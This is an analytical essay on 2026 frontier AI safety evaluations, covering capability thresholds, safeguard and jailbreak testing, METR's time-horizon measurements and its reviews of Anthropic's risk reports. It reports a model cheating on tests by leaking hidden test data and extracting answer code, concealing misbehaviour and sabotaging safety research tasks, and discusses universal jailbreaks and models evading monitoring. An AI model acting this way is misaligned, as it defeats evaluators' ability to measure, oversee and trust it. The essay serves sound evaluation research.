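Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, states its judgement about CB-1 more firmly in the executive summary than after the test results. CB-1 is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. In the summary, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Later, it writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold,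 and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as doing so. After the test results, it concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold.

The evidence better supports the weaker wording. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On a test of designing DNA that evades screening, the model met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, while Anthropic's lowest level of concern requires success on all ten.

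Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross" the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. A model would cross it by replacing the rare experts such a project needs. Mythos 5.1 did very well on the automated tests. For example, it beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants at designing RNA sequences. Anthropic considers such results necessary but not sufficient, and gave more weight to what experts saw when they worked with the model. The experts reported few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, overoptimistic plans and mistakes that only a specialist would catch. No expert has yet rated one of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist.

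This argument gives reasons that a reader can dispute, but it depends on few people. Of three chemistry experts, two rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero. The experts generally used an earlier version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that version's weaknesses were somewhat worse. Anthropic accepts that this modestly lowers its confidence. Despite the negative finding, it gave the model stricter biological safeguards than it gave weaker models. The website gentic.news argues that a single threshold at the far end of a scale biases developers toward concluding that it was "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels.

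Anthropic can also classify a result as inconclusive. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with a harmful manipulation threshold. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. OpenAI also had high scores on biology tests that might be saturated, but it assigned a High classification as a precaution. Similar evidence can therefore lead to different classifications, depending on how the developer handles uncertainty.

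### What a precautionary classification leaves unknown

From a precautionary classification, a reader learns that the developer considers the danger likely enough to justify safeguards. That may not be very likely. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost *c*, that releasing a dangerous model without them would cost *L*, and that the safeguards work. If *p* is the probability that the model is above the threshold, safeguards are worthwhile when

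*pL* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*

If the harm would be a hundred times as great as the burden of the safeguards, any probability above 1% is enough to justify the safeguards. One developer might write "treated as High" at a probability of 2% and another at 90%. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a probability for its biological classification.

The label also doesn't show how far above the threshold a model might be. Sol and Luna have the same ratings, although OpenAI describes their abilities as different. Both companies also acknowledge that the safeguards that come with the classification interfere with some legitimate work.

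Once the safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to find out whether they were necessary. Anthropic states that it may then spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. It classified Mythos 5.1 partly because the model is generally more capable than earlier ones, which it had also treated as having CB-1 capabilities without establishing that they did. A developer can therefore carry the original doubt from one model to the next without resolving it. An uplift study with real novices would help settle it far more than another set of questions.

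### The 2025 criticism and the 2026 reports

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety claims, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers published strong scores and then declared their models safe without explaining the connection. OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially outperformed experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI described the fourth as nearly saturated. Yet it classified o3 as only "on the cusp" of helping novices create biological threats. OpenAI did not explain why these results didn't warrant a higher risk classification, or what results would have.

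His cybersecurity examples are similar. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI maintained that its models did not succeed "sufficiently" on these, but gave no figure for what would be sufficient. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but gave no score. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten two of the three.

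Stein-Perlman also objected to how Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but Opus 4 was itself possibly above the threshold, so Sonnet 4 could have been weaker and still above it. OpenAI's inference about Terra and Luna in 2026 has the same form, but it is sound if Sol is below Critical and Terra and Luna are weaker than Sol.

One commenter on the post defended high thresholds, arguing that tests leave out long-term memory and continuous learning, so a model that matches experts on a test may be much less useful in practice. This is plausible, and would explain why an expert-level score need not be alarming. But a company that holds this view should state it in the report. The commenter agreed that Anthropic's lack of transparency about its reasoning was a problem.

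OpenAI's 2026 biology section addresses much of the criticism. It gives a threshold and a human baseline for each High-level test, and it uses the harder virology test format that SecureBio recommends. It also shows how performance changes with the amount of reasoning, which gives more information about elicitation than a single score. The original objection still applies to OpenAI's self-improvement section, which reports strong results and a negative finding without giving a threshold that links the two.

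Anthropic now explains at length why it thinks a model falls short of CB-2, but it doesn't say which results would have reversed the decision. Mowshowitz (2026) made the same point about the next version, released in November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agreed that the model was below CB-2, but asked what higher number would have met the threshold.

Anthropic was more specific about AI research. One of its two reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below that threshold was that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI. Because this criterion is numerical, critics can dispute the finding with other estimates. Mowshowitz rejects the equivalent finding for Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate of about 1.9 times and possibly up to three.

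A report with a good explanation can also have a misleading summary. Simula criticised Anthropic's earlier report on Mythos 5 for reporting safety regressions under a reassuring headline. In one regression, British government testers found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks.

### Results with and without safeguards

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do without safeguards, so developers need to test a version that does not refuse. They also need to test the safeguards, because the decision to release depends on them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that most companies reported only one of these two kinds of result.

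They illustrated the problem with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so as a proxy for those versions' capability they used chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and each of the other models with fewer than 15%.

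GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous on the capability test alone. If only compliance is considered, o1 looks much like Claude and Gemini, though it would be more useful to an attacker who got past its refusals. Both tests are needed to show that GPT-4o had more knowledge and weaker refusals. Bowen and colleagues describe their cut-offs of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance as arbitrary, and they do not present the exercise as a formal safety evaluation.

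How refusals are scored can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. On OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, which has an 80% threshold, the earlier model GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals counted as failures and 83.8% when they counted as correct answers. The 65% figure understates what the model knows, and the 83.8% figure may overstate it.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports both kinds of result. Its researchers searched for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat the safeguards on many different requests, and tested the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the jailbreak and with blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same share as without the jailbreak. With blocking on, it solved 10.0%, and this fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

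The 0% applies to that one attack. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours. The institute had information about the safeguards that real attackers would lack. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

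### Models in use before release

A company usually publishes a system card when it releases a model to the public, but its own staff may have been using the model for some time. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney and Maheshwari, 2026), a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends a separate report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In that report, the company would have to argue why this use is safe. A web summary of the proposal by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, published under the same title, gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

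The proposed report covers two threats, which are a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses it. For each, the company assesses means, motive and opportunity. A capability classification of High or below High mainly addresses means. It does not measure whether a model tends to act against instructions (motive) or what systems it can reach inside the company (opportunity).

IAPS designed the format to satisfy laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, all of which address risks from internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues intend the indicators on insider threats mainly for confidential submission to regulators.

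## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

One outside opinion that OpenAI cited on AI self-improvement came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do on their own. In its account of the work, published on 26 June 2026, METR said it had started to measure GPT-5.6 Sol with its best-known test and got three very different results, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. It considered none of them robust and reached its conclusion about AI research in another way.

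### From human times to a time horizon

METR's test measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the case for this unit is that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

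1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores every run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check runs that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
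4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A higher *α* means a more capable model, and *β* sets how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*.

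METR calculates the confidence interval by resampling its own data. It randomly draws groups of related tasks, then tasks, then runs, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It refits the curve to each new set and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval.

A horizon of 11 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster. A model with that horizon may not be able to do half of an employee's 11-hour jobs, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, and the people METR timed knew less about the background than an employee would. The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks of very different difficulty. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

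### Few long tasks, wide intervals

In late 2025 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The Decoder reported that METR thought the upper end was probably noise from limited data. It also reported that the model's horizon at 80% success was 27 minutes.

Those two horizons are enough to reconstruct the curve. Between 27 and 289 minutes, the task length doubles about 3.4 times while success falls only from 80% to 50%, which makes *β* about 0.4. On a curve this flat, raising the success rate at the midpoint by ten percentage points doubles the horizon. METR had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and by the formula given earlier, a success rate near 50% on 14 tasks has a standard error of 13 points. Luck in the choice of long tasks could therefore plausibly change the estimate by a factor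 of two, though this is only a rough guide because the shorter tasks also help determine the curve.

The interval also extends further above the estimate than below it. If a resample omits the long tasks that the model failed, little remains to lower the curve, and it may not cross 50% until far beyond the longest task. If a resample repeats those failures, more than 150 shorter tasks still limit how far the curve drops.

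Adding long tasks should therefore narrow the interval most at the upper end, and it did. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. The new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729, so the upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. METR still called its intervals very wide.

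The larger suite soon became too easy to measure new models well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the model had nearly saturated the suite. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

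### Errors that resampling misses

The interval is calculated as if METR's tasks were a random sample from one large pool. METR has no rigid criteria for selecting tasks, and it suspects that the tasks it added in January differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, but the estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, below the old lower limit of 4.0. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

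The interval also treats the human times as exact. Typically about four people attempted each task, and for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the intervals widened by 14%. This modest increase assumes that the errors are random. If the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon.

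Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. When they let the data determine the relationship, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. By that estimate, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They recommend publishing diagnostic plots beside the horizons, especially as the tasks get longer.

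### Three ways to score cheating

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. Sol did both. In one case its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with ReAct, a standard program for running models as agents.

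| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The same runs can produce such different results because the success rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts a task six times, succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if it counts as success, and 67% if the evaluator excludes the cheating runs. If the model cheats on all six runs, the first two rates are 0% and 100%, and the third can't be calculated. This happened on several of METR's most informative long tasks. With no data left on them, almost nothing constrained the long end of the curve, which is why the upper limit is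 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The confidence intervals don't account for the spread in estimates from 11.3 hours to more than 270, because METR computes them by resampling runs it has already scored. Under the standard rule, every resample counts a cheating run as a failure, so the interval of 5 to 40 hours shows how much the estimate would vary with other tasks and runs under that rule, but not how much it would change under a different rule. Adding a thousand long tasks would narrow each interval but could leave the three estimates just as far apart.

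Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often Sol completes a task properly when left to choose its own methods. This probably underestimates its ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting cheating as success measures how often Sol obtains a passing score, which is weak evidence of software engineering ability if the answer was in a hidden file. Discarding the cheating runs would fairly estimate honest ability if Sol cheated at random. But a model might well cheat more on tasks it finds hard, and the remaining runs would then overstate its ability.

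OpenAI faced a similar choice when it scored refusals on its tacit knowledge test. METR's three results were much further apart than OpenAI's, but METR published them all and explained the differences. It did not publish the cheating rate. It warned that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Any cheating that the reviewers missed would count as success under all three rules.

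The runs support a rough lower limit. Under the strictest rule, Sol could complete software tasks of at least several hours about half the time. The runs don't support an upper limit, which an evaluator would need to rule out a dangerous capability.

### The conclusion about AI research

METR nevertheless did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It reasoned from Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research.

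The argument also requires that the best existing models could not fully automate AI research, and METR's report on Claude Mythos 5 from 17 days earlier gives some support for this. METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but could not get one. It judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, again based partly on the trend and a small amount of information from the developer. But METR had also directly observed weaknesses that would matter in a research job. Mythos 5 misread nuanced instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

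The conclusion about Sol is plausible mainly because the threshold is so far away that even indirect evidence can be enough. Automating all of AI research means choosing which questions to pursue and noticing when a result is wrong, as well as writing code. A model could have a 71-hour horizon on well-specified software tasks and still be nowhere near automating all of this work.

But a test before release matters most when a model departs from the trend, and the trend is weak evidence against such a departure because relying on it assumes the model follows it. METR's opinion therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's scores. METR doesn't name the benchmarks, give the results, or state which scores would have changed its mind, so readers have to trust that OpenAI reported representative scores and that METR interpreted them correctly. Anyone who treats OpenAI's tests and METR's opinion as independent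 findings may be counting some of the same evidence twice.

METR had the data to support a stronger claim seven months earlier, in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It gave a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, and described the model as a low-risk incremental improvement. Readers could see that even the upper end was under six hours. For Sol, it would have been closer to the evidence to say that METR saw no sign of a large jump but could not measure the model well enough to rule one out. METR also wrote "We do not believe" without stating how confident it was.

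METR's remarks on alignment have a similar gap. METR focused on capabilities, but it noted from its own observations and from incidents OpenAI shared that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. It found this reassuring about OpenAI's monitoring, reasoning that a company that catches these things would probably also catch systematic power-seeking. But the misconduct OpenAI caught was easy to see, and a model would try to hide power-seeking. METR recognises this difficulty and says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. It adds that no one can check this with ordinary pre-release tests, because they don't give evaluators deep access to a company's internal systems.

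### Access and OpenAI's right of approval

OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read Sol's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up the model as a coding agent and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

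In return, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR describes an informal understanding that the review was for confidential information and intellectual property. It says that the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The judgement about AI research relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so it may have depended at least partly on such information.

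METR itself concludes that the public should not read the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". The arrangement cannot guarantee either, however honest METR is, because readers cannot tell whether a developer with a right of approval raised no objections or raised some that were never disclosed. METR still considers the work an excellent step forward, because it lets both sides try out the mechanics of outside evaluation before anyone formalises them.

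METR's financial dependence on AI companies is a smaller concern. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and tokens (the units they bill by), which it also uses for its own research and engineering. METR could lose this support if a company ended the relationship, but a paid contractor would lose much more.

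### What the press kept

News outlets varied in how carefully they reported METR's caveats. R&D World gave all three estimates, the interval of 13 to 11,400 hours and METR's statement that none of the numbers was a robust measurement. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) mentioned the scoring rules in its headline and explained that a time horizon is not how long the model runs.

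Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* also explained the scoring rules, but then used the 11.3-hour figure, which METR had just disowned, to rank Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Even if the figure is taken at face value, Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours lies almost entirely inside Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so either model could be well ahead of the other.

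The Decoder's headline was "OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than ...". METR's claim was narrower, covering only detected cheating by public models on METR's tasks with one particular agent program. A model that hides its cheating better would have a lower detected rate. The article did report that METR considered the performance figures barely usable.

### METR's reports since September

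METR stated its aims more explicitly in its next report under a partnership with a developer, which covered Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR (2026) set out to assess whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research there during the model's development. METR stated that it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assessing the model's alignment.

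METR had access for ten business days and used five tasks instead of the 228 in its time-horizon suite. One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested the model's judgement of conceptual arguments. The agreement was unpaid. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. In principle, a right to edit gives the developer more influence over the wording than the review that METR described for Sol.

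In the summary of its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That may well be accurate, but findings can be consistent with a determination without confirming it. The summary omits that METR expressly declined to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds.

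METR also became clearer about its confidence. In its November report on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. This still isn't a probability, but it tells readers more than "we do not believe" did in June. METR also named the main basis for a separate finding, that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It relied on the model-training task and on what Anthropic had said in a questionnaire and an interview. (METR made these observations in September, before it finished a longer assessment inside Anthropic.)

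On 20 November METR updated its time-horizon measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Their appendices include diagnostics for time horizons, a month after Nguyen and Fithian called for them, and the modelling method for another measure, which METR calls MCI.

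The update adds much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Longer tasks deal with the ceiling that made Sol hard to measure, but most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If those estimates were all off by the factor of 2.3 from ErnestScribbler's analysis, a measured horizon of 40 hours could actually be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours, and an interval from resampling would not show this error.

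METR also added a few tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas it had rated models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". So the models are improving, but METR has too few such tasks to fit a trend.

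These results may be more relevant than any time horizon to the question METR was asked about Sol, because choosing what to test is part of AI research and a long coding task with an answer key is not a good substitute for it. Evidence from workplaces supports this. In the week of the update, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Faisal also describes investor Ramez Naam's analysis of internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon on real work at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, and found that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher.

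## METR's assessments of Anthropic with redacted evidence

In August 2026 METR began studying the pace of AI research from inside Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there and saw far more than OpenAI had shown them for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published.

METR released three documents that autumn, two of them reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), released on 20 October, assessed the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR published the other two on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covered the danger that AI will automate research and development, and *Independent Assessment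 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models.

The 186-page Risk Report covers February to July 2026 and includes unreleased models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before. Anthropic was less confident partly because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026).

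| | Misalignment review | Automated-research review | Acceleration assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal Risk Report only | A private version of the Risk Report and extensive other internal data | Internal data and about 15 interviews with staff |
| Anthropic's rights | Veto publication, redact any part | Redact any non-public information | Redact any non-public information |
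| Redactions | None | METR describes those that were important to its conclusions | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### Scope statements and redaction summaries

Each review opens with a note on the conditions under which METR wrote it, and a scope statement describes what the evaluators examined and how thoroughly. In the misalignment review, Jurkovic and colleagues say they worked only from the internal Risk Report and call the review "relatively lightweight".

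A reviewer who has only Anthropic's Risk Report can assess its reasoning but can't find out whether Anthropic misread a monitoring log or left out an unfavourable result. This limits what the reviewer's agreement or disagreement could mean. For example, one of the eight claims in Anthropic's misalignment argument is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and its alignment tests. Individually, two of them make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". The reviewer can ask whether these four moderate judgements add up to a strong one. They do if the lines of evidence are independent, but a model that was good at hiding its aims might pass several of the checks for the same reason.

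A redaction summary sets out who could remove material, whether they did, and whether the conclusions depend on what is missing. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed during its review. They made minor wording changes, clarified some points and improved some of their methodology after feedback. But Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, and readers never see reviews that a company has blocked.

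METR had used simpler versions of the summary before. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February report, METR tried to mark conclusions that drew on non-public evidence, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

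METR set out its current approach in a statement on risk assessment on 14 October 2026. When METR applied this approach at Anthropic, the evaluators had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The second disclosure is more useful because a company could redact a hundred employees' names without weakening the argument, or redact a single number that the whole argument depends on.

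### Low risk and a threshold plausibly crossed

In the automated-research review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. METR also found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

The threshold concerns speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the definition in the policy that Anthropic adopted in July. It has two conditions:

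1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
2. Automation of research by AI plausibly explains this, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

A company can meet both conditions while its researchers still choose the experiments, read the results and decide what to train. For a catastrophe, something else has to go wrong, such as models improving with so little human involvement that nobody notices a dangerous flaw in time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that even in October, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". An early-warning threshold is supposed to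 come before the danger, so if a company crosses it while risk is still low, the threshold is in about the right place.

If METR had given the section a single verdict of "agree", readers would have assumed that it also accepted Anthropic's position on the threshold. A verdict of "disagree" would have suggested that it considered the July models dangerous. The level of risk also matters for whether Anthropic should have been running those models, while the threshold matters for how soon it needs to prepare for faster progress.

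In May, METR had also judged a conclusion separately from the evidence for it. Reviewing the same section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but considered the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

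"Plausible" is a weak word, compatible with a probability of 20% or 60%, and METR attached no number to it. It was still closer to Anthropic's private view than Anthropic's public wording was:

| Date and place | Who | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August, public Risk Report | Anthropic | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August, private Risk Report | Anthropic | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
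| Early November, share-offering document | Anthropic | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November, automated-research review | METR | Plausible that the July models had crossed it |
| 6 November, personal blog | Cotra | Already crossed, from her reading of METR's assessment |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) is the source for the private wording. In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. Using figures from that report, METR calculated the speed-up implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators as 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

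METR's criticism is fair. Anthropic's public sentence accurately gave its best guess, but left out how close the guess was to the threshold and how uncertain it was. With an estimate of 1.97 and a wide margin of error, the threshold is almost as likely to have been crossed as not. Anthropic could have published the word "plausible" without revealing anything about how it trains models.

### The estimated speed-up

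For the acceleration assessment, METR had roughly two and a half full-time-equivalent staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, forecasts for a future model, and data on computing power, staffing and AI use. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models to test, so it relied on Anthropic's records and on what Anthropic's staff said about the models.

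Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were likely getting better at about double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They called this highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The published part of the case is mainly an analysis of AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks:

| Basis | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
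|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Changing the assumed distribution produces the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The wider range is therefore a better guide to what can be concluded from AECI, and its lower end would mean almost no acceleration.

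METR suggested two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A slow period before October 2025 would also inflate the result, because the estimate is a ratio. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20% higher than the rate METR measured for that period, an acceleration of 1.9 becomes 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6.

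The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. Later internal models stayed on the faster trend. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include models that never went on sale.

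METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current increase, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

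These degrees of confidence are easy to tell apart: METR was "confident" about compute, thought a doubling "likely", and called its 80% a guess.

In informal polls on Slack, where Anthropic employees voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, sketches how it could fit with a doubling overall. Training compute did not grow faster, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Suppose that the rate of improvement depends equally on researchers' labour *L* and the computing power for experiments *C*:

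rate ∝ √(*L* × *C*)

If AI doesn't change *C*, labour has to become four to nine times as productive to double or triple the rate. Cotra puts today's figure at around ten, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The match with the polls is suggestive, but it would disappear with a different exponent in the formula.

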